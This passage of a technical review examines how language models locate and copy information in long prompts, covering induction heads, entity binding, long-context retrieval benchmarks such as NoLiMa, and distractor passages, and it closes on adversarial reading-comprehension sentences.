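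It is also unclear whether "content" here means meaning. Two sentences from the same scene tend to be surrounded by many of the same words, such as the characters' names. By the middle layers, where the reader heads are, earlier heads may have collected those words at each position. A reader head could then find the right scene by matching the words in a wide stretch of text, regardless of their order. The rule based on the previous eight tokens would miss this. In retrieved documents, such a head might still select a distractor that mentions all the right names.

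### Choosing among several successors

Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, created the competition themselves. They studied induction heads in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, by repeating a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times. Each word then had several earlier occurrences with the same successor, and the heads distributed their attention differently:

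- Head 1 attended mostly to the latest repetition.
- Head 4 attended about equally to all of them.
- Head 6 preferred the first.
- Head 7 spread its attention like head 4 but included the words around each successor.

*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses lists of items to study how induction heads contribute to recalling things in order. It describes earlier work in which heads with high induction scores also attended to the tokens around the original token, much as head 7 does.

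Saanum and Schulz then scrambled the words of the third repetition, so that its word order no longer helped to predict the text. Heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to it. In a harder test, Saanum and Schulz made three scrambled versions of the phrase, A, B and C, and presented each three times in a mixed order such as A, B, A, C, B, C, A, B, C. A given word had different successors in different versions. Most of the heads attended more to the successor from the version that matched the current one.

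All three versions contain the same words, so a head that compared only which words were nearby could not tell them apart. The heads must have used word order, at least indirectly. This is good evidence of literal matching over more than one token, and this matching is also more precise than the scene-level choices in the novels require. The comparison does not test matching by meaning, because no version paraphrased another.

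Head 7 attended evenly to the different versions at first and attended more to the matching one only after the third phrase. Saanum and Schulz suggest that the head adapts as the text proceeds, perhaps using a signal about its prediction errors. A simpler explanation may partly account for the delay. In the example order, the first two phrases have no earlier copy of the same version, so the head has no matching successor to attend to until the third.

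The preferences of heads 1 and 6 could affect experiments with distractors. If the café sentence comes last in the prompt, a head like head 1 may attend to it because of its position, regardless of its wording or meaning. Researchers would need to vary the order of the passages to rule this out. But the study covers only one small model and one phrase, so it is unclear how common these preferences are.

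### From attention to cause

If a head attends to the café sentence and the model answers "Anton Moe", the attention may not have caused the answer. Once the model has written "An", many heads will attend to the rest of his name just to complete it, so only attention before the first token can show how the model chose the passage. Even then, the head's output may have little effect on the answer. Oskin disabled no heads, and in the census a rule in the analysis copied the next token, so the heads themselves did not have to. Saanum and Schulz disabled no heads either.

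Recorded attention can still provide causal evidence about the matching step if the researcher changes the text. When Saanum and Schulz scrambled one repetition, the scrambling caused two heads to stop attending to it. The novels in the census don't allow this comparison, because the wording, subject and distance of each earlier place all varied together.

Masking a head tests whether it affects the answer but doesn't isolate the matching step, because masking removes everything the head does. A narrower intervention masks only some of the numbers that a head uses for matching. Many models encode a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in its query and key, some pairs quickly and others slowly. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) cites an experiment by Chiang and Yogatama (2025) that masked some of these pairs in retrieval heads. Masking the slow pairs sharply reduced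 the accuracy of answers about long texts, but masking the fast pairs did not. The slow pairs change little over short distances, so they are well suited to matching content wherever it occurs, though that content could be a word or its meaning.

Recording attention would also make the rewording test on the Halden prompt more specific. Suppose the café sentence becomes "A café near the crossing was planned by Anton Moe", which has the same length, and the heads attend to it less and the model switches from "Moe" to "Solberg". The researcher could then rerun the new prompt with the heads' attention weights from the old one. If the model went back to "Moe", the heads' attention to the café sentence would be a cause of the wrong answer, and the repeated wording would be the reason they attended to it.

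## Choosing between similar sentences: how the wrong name gets retrieved

The Halden passages so far differ in wording, so a head could use the wording to choose among them. Retrieved documents are often more uniform. Suppose the prompt contains a register of twenty bridges, with entries such as "The Halden bridge was designed by Ingrid Solberg" and "The Moss bridge was designed by Karin Vold". Every name follows "bridge was designed by", so only the town can be used to find the right entry. To answer correctly, the model has to keep each town linked to its designer. Researchers call this entity binding.

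### Retrieval by position, by item and by pointer

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that a model tags an entity and its attribute with the same abstract "binding ID", and answers a question by looking for the attribute with the matching ID. When they swapped the activations of two attributes, the model still paired each attribute with its original entity. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) then found that part of a model's activations encodes the order in which entities and attributes appear, and that changing this part affects which attributes the model pairs with which entities.

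This work led to the view that models retrieve by position. The model works out that the question concerns, say, the second sentence, and then reads the answer from the second sentence. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, argue that this is enough only for short lists. They distinguish three mechanisms. For the text "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and the question "What does Ann love?", these work as follows:

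- *Positional*: the model stores the number of the sentence about Ann, which is 2, and retrieves the food from sentence 2.
- *Lexical*: the model stores the queried item, "Ann", and retrieves the food from the sentence that contains it.
- *Reflexive*: the model stores a pointer to the answer, "pie", and follows it to that word in the text.

A model needs something like the reflexive mechanism to answer "Who loves pie?" because the residual stream at "Ann" cannot contain "pie", which comes later. A search for "pie" would therefore not lead to "Ann". Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that the model stores a pointer to "Ann" at "pie" in the text, copies this pointer to "pie" in the question, and uses it at the last token of the prompt to find "Ann".

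### A pair of prompts that separates them

In an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore wrote pairs of prompts like this one:

| | Original prompt | Counterfactual prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Sentence 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Sentence 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Sentence 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
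| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Correct answer | tea | pie |

They then patched the residual stream at the last token from the counterfactual prompt into the original one, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. The patch therefore carries what the model has stored about the counterfactual question, which could be the number 2, the name "Ann" or a pointer to "pie". In the original prompt, each of these leads to a different food:

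| What the model uses from the patch | Where it leads in the original prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence number 2 | "Joe loves jam" | jam |
| The item "Ann" | "Ann loves ale" | ale |
| The pointer to "pie" | "Pete loves pie" | pie |
| Nothing | "Tim loves tea" | tea |

The model would also output "pie" if the patch contained the answer itself instead of a pointer to it. To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the counterfactual answer to a food that the original prompt never mentions, such as cod. A patch containing the answer should still make the model output "cod", while a pointer would have no "cod" in the prompt to refer to. Patching at the chosen layer did not produce "cod", but patching one layer later, after retrieval, did.

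### Lists of twenty sentences

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote ten tasks about subjects such as music, sports and objects in boxes. They ran two of the tasks on all nine models, and all ten on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The main experiments used lists of 20 sentences or clauses of the same form.

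When the patch pointed to the first or last sentence, the positional mechanism determined most answers. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of them. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms accounted for many of the others. The model relied on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first in its sentence, and mainly on the lexical one when it came last.

The 20% is a share of outcomes after patching, not the model's accuracy on ordinary questions. Many of the remaining outcomes matched none of the three predictions, but these answers clustered around the sentence the positional mechanism pointed to. For example, if the patch pointed to sentence 10, the model might answer from sentence 9 or 11. The positional signal in the middle is therefore mostly imprecise rather than missing.

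The blurring increased as Gur-Arieh and colleagues raised the number of sentences from 3 to 20. The results changed little when they padded the shorter lists with filler to match the length of the longest, so the number of competing sentences mattered more than the length of the text. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) replicated the positional experiment in Gemma-2-2B and found that the mechanism predicted the model's behaviour well at the beginning and end of the list but poorly in the middle.

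### The combined model

To describe how the mechanisms combine, Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula that gives each sentence $i$ a score:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}} \, \mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L] \, \mathbb{1}[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R] \, \mathbb{1}[i = i_R]$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the sentences that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of exactly one sentence. The positional term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, so it also raises the scores of neighbouring sentences. Its width $\sigma$ depends on the position, and in the fitted model it was larger in the middle of the list than at the start.

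On the music task, the formula's predictions matched Gemma-2-2B's behaviour with an average Jensen–Shannon similarity of 0.95. This measure compares two probability distributions and equals 1 when they are identical, so the score does not mean that the formula predicted 95% of answers correctly. Treating all 20 sentences as equally likely scored 0.50, and the purely positional view, which puts all the probability on one sentence, scored 0.44. Replacing the bell curve with a single point, while keeping the other two mechanisms, reduced the similarity to 0.85. The formula did about as well on a sports task and in Qwen2.5-7B, scoring from 0.92 to 0.95. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues averaged the model's distributions over 150 patched runs for each combination of positions before comparing them, which hides variation between individual prompts.

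### How a neighbouring passage can win

The bell curve offers a different explanation of distraction. Suppose the Halden bridge is the tenth entry in the register and the Moss bridge is the eleventh. With an invented weight of $w_{\text{pos}} = 4$, a narrow curve ($\sigma = 0.5$) would favour Solberg over Vold by about 16 to 1, and a wide one ($\sigma = 2$) by only 1.1 to 1. Vold's share depends only on being listed next to Solberg, so a name could be retrieved from a passage with the wrong words and the wrong meaning, such as an entry about a lighthouse in another town.

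Normally the other mechanisms would prevent this. A lexical term that adds 3 points to the Halden entry would restore Solberg's lead to about 22 to 1, even with the wide curve. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that when the positional mechanism and one of the others pointed to the same sentence, Gemma-2-2B consistently gave the right answer. Their patches create a conflict that an ordinary question does not, so the experiments show how a positional error could happen but not how often it does.

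Positional errors should be more likely when the lexical signal is weak. In another experiment with Gemma-2-2B, Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the entries, up to a total of about 10,000 tokens. The lexical mechanism lost influence, while the positional one gained slightly but became less precise. In the first half of the list, almost no positional information remained except for the first entry. They suggest this could help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long prompts.

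The prompt's format may matter too. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studied sentences that remove an object from a box and found signs that the effect of the removal similarly spread to other boxes. This spread was much weaker or absent when the prompt included two worked examples, so giving a model examples may reduce the problem.

If a model outputs "Karin Vold", researchers could test for a positional error by moving the Moss passage away from the answer passage and putting an unrelated one in its place. If the model still outputs "Vold", something in the Moss passage is causing the error. If it outputs the name from the unrelated passage instead, position is the better explanation.

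### Order of mention

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) helps explain the crowding in the middle. Zhou gave models lists such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear" and measured how the state at the last token changed when the question switched from Alice to Bob. The average change over many lists is a vector that represents the move from the first fact to the second.

Zhou then added such vectors to questions about new lists of four facts. In a list that began "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", adding the vector to the question about Petra should produce "amaranth". Across all possible switches, Qwen2.5-7B gave the predicted answer in 84% of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 54% and Llama-3.1-8B in 36%. Random vectors of the same length almost never produced the predicted answer. The vector contains no information about Freya or amaranth, so the model must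 have taken the answer from whichever fact was second.

The order that matters is that of the facts, not the names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. After a question about a person like Carol, the model's state was closer to the typical state for the fact's number than to the one for the name's number. This held in at least 96% of cases in all three models.

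In lists of up to eight facts, the states for later facts were closer together than those for the first few. The closer a fact's state was to its nearest neighbour, the less reliably the vector reached it. Zhou offers this as a geometric explanation for the blurring that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found. On this account, the model would confuse the tenth and eleventh bridges because it represents "tenth" and "eleventh" in nearly the same way, although Zhou's lists were too short to test this directly.

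### Competing keys with shared words

Which mechanism is most common depends on the model's architecture. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) applied the same patching test to 22 models. Thirteen use the same rotary position encoding (RoPE) in every layer, and in all thirteen the positional mechanism was the most common of the three. The other nine vary the encoding between layers, and in each of them either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism was the most common. In 7% to 43% of cases, depending on the model, patching changed the answer to one that fitted none of the three mechanisms.

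Enouen and Galhotra also tested whether these differences affect distraction. They used small models that shared the same training settings but differed in architecture. Each prompt contained four keys made of four random words, such as "daughter-others-prop-sudo", and each key had its own number. The model had to give the number for one key, while the other three served as distractors. The table shows accuracy in texts of 16,000 tokens:

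| Words shared by all four keys | RoPE in every layer | RoPE only in layers with a short attention span |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 97.0% | 88.2% |
| 1 | 90.8% | 73.0% |
| 2 | 84.6% | 57.4% |
| 3 | 70.8% | 52.6% |

Shared words made the task harder for both models, especially the one in the right-hand column, which relies less on position. In texts of 32,000 tokens, at least three quarters of each model's errors were numbers that belonged to a competing key. When they made errors, then, the models had usually found the right kind of sentence but chosen the wrong one.

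A third model used RoPE in every layer but limited the attention span in half of them. It also did worse than the first model, although the two used a similar mix of mechanisms, so relying less on position cannot explain all the differences in accuracy.

Enouen and Galhotra describe keys with more shared words as more similar in meaning, but their test varied only the words and included no keys that expressed the same thing in different words. They also shuffled the words within each key, so the shared words did not necessarily appear in the same order. The result is evidence that repeated words can distract a model even when their order changes.

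### What "lexical" leaves open

Enouen and Galhotra group the lexical and reflexive mechanisms together as "semantic", a label that in both cases refers to the identity of the queried item. Lee and colleagues also define the lexical mechanism by the item's identity. If the question and the sentence both say "medicine", the model could be matching the token, as a token induction head would, or the idea of medicine.

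None of these experiments replaced the queried item with a synonym or an alias, so a model could match the item's name literally. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did vary the rest of the sentence, using twelve phrasings such as "is stored in", "was left in" and "ended up in", and the results stayed the same. The mechanisms therefore do not require every sentence to have identical wording.

The researchers also replaced the queried name in the counterfactual prompt with one that the original prompt did not contain, such as "Max" instead of "Ann". After patching, the model fell back on the blurred positional signal. "Max" refers to nobody in the original text, but an alias such as "the drug" could refer to the medicine in one of the boxes. If researchers changed the counterfactual question and text to say "drug" and left "medicine" in the original, a model that matched meanings should choose the box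 with the medicine, while one that matched tokens should fall back on the positional signal, as happened with "Max".

Even the positional mechanism requires a match, because the model has to find the sentence about Ann before it can store that sentence's position. In Zhou's experiments, the model's state after the question mostly reflected the person's name in the first layer and the order of the fact in later layers. In between, the model must have matched the name in the question to a fact in the list, either by its tokens or by what they refer to. A wrong answer from a neighbouring sentence could therefore come from an imprecise position after a correct match, whether the model matched by wording or by meaning.

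## Planting a fact: asking for it by its word or by a description

In the entity-binding tests, the question always used the same name for a person or object as the text did. Researchers can remove this overlap by hiding a sentence in a long text and asking about it in words the sentence does not contain. They can also ask about it in its own words, keeping the text and the answer the same. Any difference in accuracy between the two questions then mostly reflects how well the model finds the sentence, so comparing them is a fairly direct test of the matching step.

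### Questions that share no word with the answer

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) introduced a needle-in-a-haystack test in which the question and the needle share almost no words. The haystack is made of book snippets. One needle reads "Then Stuart mentioned that he has been vegan for years." The model has to identify which character cannot eat fish-based meals, and answering requires knowing that vegans do not eat fish. In a harder version, the question is who cannot eat brandade, so answering also requires knowing that brandade is made with cod.

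Most models could do this in short texts but not in long ones. Even GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% accuracy in short texts to 69.7% in texts of 32,000 tokens. At that length, 11 of the 13 models scored less than half their short-text scores. Direct questions, which reuse the needle's words, were much easier in long texts. Modarressi and colleagues conclude that it is hard for attention to locate the needle in a long text when there is no literal match. Later models such as GPT-4.1 did better, but an appendix to *NoLiMa* reports that they too declined at lengths far below the maximum their developers claim.

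Small models still do badly on the test. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports scores for two of them, along with their scores on a question-answering task from RULER, another long-text benchmark:

| Model and test | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RULER | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
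| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, RULER | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% |

The two tests differ in more than their wording, so the gap between their scores does not measure how much a shared word helps. A model may also fail NoLiMa because it doesn't know what brandade is. But not knowing the word would lower its score as much in a short text as in a long one, so it cannot explain why Qwen3-4B lost almost nine tenths of its score between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens.

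The same paper proposes adjusting the model's position encoding according to the question. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000. It helped Qwen3-4B much less at 32,000 tokens, raising its score only to 8.3%. Rotary position encoding changes the queries and keys but not the values, so the gains must start in how queries match keys, and at least some of the original failures came from attention to the wrong places.

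### Adding a sentence that repeats the keyword

Modarressi and colleagues also tested adding a distractor to the haystack, a sentence that contained the question's keyword but had nothing to do with the answer. For the question about brandade, this could be a sentence that mentions the dish without saying who can eat it.

The added sentence made long texts considerably harder. Modarressi and colleagues define a model's effective length as the longest text in which it keeps at least 85% of its short-text score. GPT-4o's effective length was 8,000 tokens in the ordinary test but only 1,000 with the distractor, and Llama-3.3-70B did worse.

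The haystack already contained many irrelevant sentences, so adding one more should have little effect unless the repeated word matters. This is good evidence that shared wording can mislead a model. The set-up also resembles the Halden prompt, because in both the answer passage expresses the right meaning in other words and only the distractor contains a literal match.

The result does not show that the model copied its answer from the distractor. A distractor can hurt performance without containing a rival name, because attention to the repeated keyword leaves less for the needle. The model might then guess, or name a character from elsewhere in the book snippets. Modarressi and colleagues also did not test a paraphrased distractor, so their results cannot show which kind hurts performance more.

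### One passage, two questions

In the same preprint as the census of attention in novels, Oskin asked about each planted passage in two ways. Each passage gave a seven-digit code for something named by a key word, in a phrase like "the secret code for the …". Three other sentences in the same format gave codes for other things. One question used the key word, and the other described the thing without using any content word from the passage, such as asking about "the pet" when the passage mentioned a cat.

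The table shows how often three models gave the correct code. In the last two rows, the passage was 32,000 tokens back for Mistral-7B and 128,000 tokens back for the Llama models.

| Question | Distance | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Description | 1,000 tokens | 95.1% | 88.9% | 98.8% |
| Description | 3,000 tokens | 71.6% | 60.5% | 97.5% |
| Description | 5,000 tokens | 63.0% | 44.4% | 84.0% |
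| Description | 20,000 tokens | – | 17.3% | 75.3% |
| Description | 32,000 or 128,000 tokens | 7.4% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Exact word | 32,000 or 128,000 tokens | 88.9% | 93.8% | 93.9% |

Most of these figures come from 81 or 82 questions, but the exact-word result for Llama-3.1-8B comes from only 16. The larger model could use descriptions over much longer distances than the smaller ones, but it failed on all 82 questions at 128,000 tokens. There is no measurement between 20,000 and 128,000 tokens, so its performance could have collapsed anywhere in that range.

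The last two rows are the most informative. The models could still copy a code from far away when the question named the thing, so copying worked at that distance. They failed to find the passage when the question only described the thing.

The successes at 1,000 tokens show that a model can copy exact tokens from a passage it found without an exact match. A seven-digit code is an arbitrary string, so the model has to copy it verbatim, which token induction heads do in the dual-route model. But the question shared no content word with the passage, so the model had to find the passage without matching the key word. The artificial induction head that Kim and colleagues built combines copying and matching in much the same way. Different heads may do the matching and the copying here, so the result does not show that an individual token head matches by meaning.

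At long distance, the models did worse than if they had picked one of the four codes at random. Random choice would give the right code in about 20 of 81 cases, but Mistral-7B was right in 6 and the 70B model in none. The models may have answered without using the codes, or consistently chosen one of the competing codes, perhaps because it was closer to the question.

A model's success with nearby descriptions can also depend on a worked example in the prompt. The texts used for the results above had one near the end. Without it, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at 3,000 tokens dropped from 60.5% to 8.6%, and the 70B model's from 97.5% to 81.5%. Smaller models apparently need an example of the expected kind of answer to use a description reliably, even at short range. At long range, removing the example made little difference, with 9 correct answers out of 81 for Mistral-7B and 13 out of 81 for Llama-3.1-8B.

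Oskin tested Llama-3.1-8B with different background texts for the near and far tests, which makes the model's drop in accuracy at 128,000 tokens harder to interpret. But its accuracy had already fallen from 88.9% at 1,000 tokens to 17.3% at 20,000 tokens with the same kind of background. The other two models were tested with one kind of background throughout and show the same pattern.

The drop is steeper than in NoLiMa, where GPT-4o still answered 69.7% of questions in texts of 32,000 tokens. One reason may be that 32,000 tokens is the length of the whole NoLiMa text, and the needle can be anywhere in it, often much closer to the question. The main NoLiMa test also has no competing sentences in the same format. The models differ too, so Oskin's results don't rule out that some models can use a description at long range.

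### What distance changes

Rotary position encoding may explain this. Over a long distance, the fast-rotating pairs of numbers in the query and the key no longer line up, so they contribute little to the match. Oskin calculates that in Mistral-7B, 39 of a head's 64 pairs are still usable at a distance of 200 tokens, 26 at 3,000 and 15 at 32,000. Fifteen pairs might be enough to match an exact repeat of a word but not a description.

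If this were the whole explanation, moving the passage closer should help. Oskin tested this in Mistral-7B by changing the position encoded in the passage's keys so that the passage seemed to be just over 8,000 tokens away. With three competitors, correct answers to exact-word questions rose from 20 to 24 out of 25, while correct answers to questions that used a description stayed at 1 out of 25. The model had answered 63% of description questions at 5,000 tokens, so there could still be a threshold between the two distances. But accuracy falls abruptly between them, even though usable pairs are lost only gradually.

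Another experiment suggests that Llama-3.1-8B contains the information needed to match by meaning but doesn't use it. Oskin ranked the distant passages by comparing their content with the question, using vectors derived from the model's own heads, and moved the selected passages closer to the question. The selection included the described passage in all 27 cases, but the model gave the right code in none of them. The ranking had an easier task than the model, because it only had to include the right passage in the selection, not put it first.

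Exact positions matter very little for distant exact-word matches. When Oskin gave every distant token the same encoded position, Mistral-7B still found every planted code. Oskin compares distant text to a bag of passages, but word order within each passage still has some effect, because earlier layers have already copied information from neighbouring tokens into each key. A distant phrase such as "bridge was designed by" could therefore still match as a phrase.

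### The moment the model reads the key word

So far, most of the Halden predictions have concerned attention at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to write a name. Oskin's next experiment suggests that the important match can happen earlier. It hid the passage from all tokens before a chosen point, so that only later tokens could attend to it. The questions in these tests used the exact key word. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B with the passage brought into range:

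| First token that can attend to the passage | No competitors | Three competitors |
|---|---:|---:|
| The key word in the question | 16 of 16 | 8 of 8 |
| A few tokens before the code begins, after the key word | 14–15 of 16 | 3–4 of 8 |
| The token that predicts the first digit | 8 of 16 | 2 of 8 |

When other codes competed, the model needed access to the passage while it was processing the key word in the question. If it gained access only later, it scored little above the two in eight expected from choosing randomly among the four codes. The boundary was even sharper in a test with 81 questions and three competing codes. The model gave the right code for 75 questions when the passage became visible one position before the key word, and for none when it became visible one position after. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same boundary in a test of eight questions.

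The two sets of tests gave different results without competitors. In the first set, the model still gave most of its answers with late access. In the larger set, it answered 25 of 28 questions with early access and none with late access. Competition is therefore not always necessary for the effect, although Oskin describes the effect mainly as a result of competition.

Early access alone was not enough either. When Oskin removed the passage after the model had read the question but before it wrote the digits, the model failed every time. Plausibly, the model uses the key word to identify a passage, stores some sign of which one it is, and then returns to it to copy the code. This would resemble the pointers and sentence numbers that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in lists of similar sentences. Oskin did not identify what the model stores.

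This is stronger evidence about matching than recorded attention, because the text stays the same and only the access to it changes. It also means researchers could miss the decisive step if they recorded attention only at the final token. In the Halden prompt, the match might depend on the token "Halden" in the question rather than on "bridge was designed by". The café sentence does not mention Halden, so it might be less likely to mislead the model than the toy calculation suggested. A sentence like "The café in Halden was the work of Anton Moe" shares less of the phrasing but contains the key word.

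Systems that fetch documents while the model is writing its answer may add a passage too late for the model to use it. In one test, the right passage arrived only after Mistral-7B had generated its key word. The passage was fully visible, but it received only 5% to 8% of the attention it would have received if present from the start. The model gave the right code in 1 of 81 cases, and in all 81 when it processed the question again with the passage in place.

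### Naming the described thing first

If a distant passage responds to a word but not to a description, the model could first turn the description into a word. Oskin tested this by asking the models to name the described thing before giving the code. With the full text available, this had a large effect:

| Model and distance | Code asked for directly | Thing named first | Right name produced |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
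| Mistral-7B, 32,000 tokens | 9 of 81 | 56 of 81 | 58 of 81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 128,000 tokens | 13 of 81 | 61 of 81 | 64 of 81 |

The number of correct codes is close to the number of correct names, so most of the remaining errors probably came from the naming. When Oskin supplied a correct name, Llama-3.1-8B gave the right code in all 59 cases.

A model can name something in a passage it cannot find, perhaps because a description such as "the pet" is enough to suggest "cat". Oskin's results support this. He built a system that withholds most of the distant text from the model until a rare word in the question or answer triggers its retrieval. In this system, Llama-3.1-8B still produced the right name in 53 of 81 cases, compared with 63 when the whole text was available. The model therefore seems to do much of the interpretation using its training and the nearby text, and then to search the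 distant text with the resulting word.

The remedy depends on the name being right and on the passage using the same one. If the model named "dog" and a distractor gave a code for a dog, naming could make the wrong answer more likely. Naming also does not remove competition between similar passages. On Mistral-7B, competing sentences were often available to the model before Oskin's system fetched the right one, and the model gave the correct code in only 36 of 81 cases. Keeping the competitors out raised this to 45. In 17 of the 20 cases where the system had fetched the right passage and processed the question again, the model still answered from a competitor that was already there.

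Longer reasoning worked less well than a short instruction to name the thing. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason before it answers, produced the right name in 66 of 81 cases with the full text but gave the right code in only 43. Modarressi and colleagues also found that models struggled with long texts even when they reasoned step by step.

### Newer models and facts that contradict common knowledge

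Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, adapted NoLiMa for newer models and asked them to cite the lines that supported their answers. The texts ranged from 10,000 to 1 million characters (roughly 250,000 tokens). In one version, they added a second sentence that supplied the missing knowledge, for instance that brandade is a fish-based dish. Unlike the sentence about the vegan character, this one repeats the question's key word. If models relied mainly on wording, they should find the sentence about brandade more often.

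| Model | Cites the sentence without the key word | Cites the sentence with the key word |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 98.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.5% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4% | 80.8% |
| o3-mini | 54.9% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% | 21.4% |

The results for o3-mini fit the prediction well, and those for Gemini 2.5 Flash fit it less well. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 show the opposite pattern, but a citation is only an indirect sign of what a model found. If a model can already define brandade, it can answer without the second sentence and may not cite it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash cited both sentences almost every time, so a missing key word need not seriously hinder stronger models. They may reword the question before searching, as in Oskin's remedy, but the citations do not show how they found the lines.

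Banerjee and colleagues also replaced the second sentence with a false one to keep models from relying on what they already know. For example, the false sentence might be that falafel contains minced lamb, so the vegan character cannot eat it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash still answered well. GLM-5.2's accuracy fell only from 79% to 72%, but GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 28% to 8%. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the Claude Sonnet models also declined sharply, especially when answers also needed correct citations to count.

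Banerjee and colleagues attribute the decline to the conflict with world knowledge, but a difference between the templates may also contribute. The true sentences attribute the fact to a named character, as in "Then … mentioned that Brandade is a fish-based dish", while the false ones name nobody. The template uses the same placeholder for this character's name and the vegan's. If Banerjee and colleagues filled in the same name both times, a model could match the word "brandade" and copy the nearby name without using the other sentence. The false version would remove both that shortcut and the true fact.

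The model needs these added sentences to answer, so they are not distractors. The experiment tests whether a model can combine a passage that shares the key word with one that does not, but not what happens when the passage with the key word leads to a wrong name.

Asking for citations improved the answers in many cases. In texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, Claude Sonnet and Gemini models gained 9 to 19 percentage points when they had to cite lines as well as answer. GPT-OSS-120B did not benefit. In the example format, the line numbers come before the answer, so the request may work somewhat like naming: the model has to pick a passage before it writes the name.

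### Meaning nearby, wording at a distance

Oskin's results suggest that the kind of distractor that misleads a model may depend on how far the distractor is from the question. Models can find a passage near the question from a description, so a nearby distractor with a similar meaning might mislead them too. Descriptions mostly fail in these models when the passage is far away, so at that distance a distractor that repeats the key word might be more likely to mislead them than one with a similar meaning.

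The toy calculation for the Halden passages can illustrate this. Suppose that a head's sensitivity to wording stays at $a = 1$, while its sensitivity to meaning falls from $b = 10$ near the question to $b = 2$ far away. These numbers are invented, as before:

| Distance | Solberg (answer) | Moe (repeats wording) | Vold (paraphrase) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Near, $b = 10$ | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| Far, $b = 2$ | 8% | 86% | 6% |

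The distractor that repeats the question's wording competes strongly with the answer passage at both distances, and at long range it gets most of the attention. The paraphrased distractor and the answer passage both lose influence with distance. If the answer passage repeated the question's wording, as many do, it would not lose influence in the same way.

This is an inference, because the experiments did not test it directly. Oskin's competing passages had the same format as the right passage but did not contain the question's key word, so the exact word always pointed to the right answer. The experiments show that a shared word helps a model find a distant passage, but not how often a shared word in a wrong passage leads the model to copy from it. Modarressi and colleagues did put the key word in an irrelevant sentence, and it hurt performance more as the text grew longer, as one would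 expect if wording mattered more at a distance. But they varied the length of the whole text, not the distance between the distractor and the question.

Prompts with retrieved documents may often be short enough for a description to work. With five passages of 200 tokens each, the furthest is only about 1,000 tokens from the question, and at that distance all three of Oskin's models answered most questions that used a description. With a hundred such passages, the first would be about 20,000 tokens away. At that distance, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 17.3% of these questions, while the 70B model answered 75.3%. A small model given many documents would therefore be the most likely to depend on repeated words.

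## Retrieved passages: do shared words or shared meaning mislead more?

Tests with planted facts measure how well a model finds the right passage. Studies of question answering with misleading passages measure how often a wrong passage changes the answer. Most of these studies record only whether the answer is right, so they would count "Anton Moe" and "Karin Vold" as the same error in the Halden prompt. Few examine the model's internal workings.

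### Sentences that imitate the question

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added one misleading sentence to each paragraph of a reading test. The test, SQuAD, asks questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and every answer is a phrase from the paragraph. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", the added sentence was "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Jia and Liang built these sentences in four steps:

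1. Change the question's meaning by replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones.
2. Pick a false answer of the same type as the right one.
3. Turn the altered question and the false answer into a statement.
4. Have crowdworkers correct the grammar and reject any sentence that conflicts with the right answer.

Across 16 systems, the average F1 score (word overlap with the right answer) fell from 75.4 to 36.4 when each question used the approved sentence that hurt the system most. With a randomly chosen approved sentence, the average still fell to about 47, while people's scores fell from 92.6 to 89.2.

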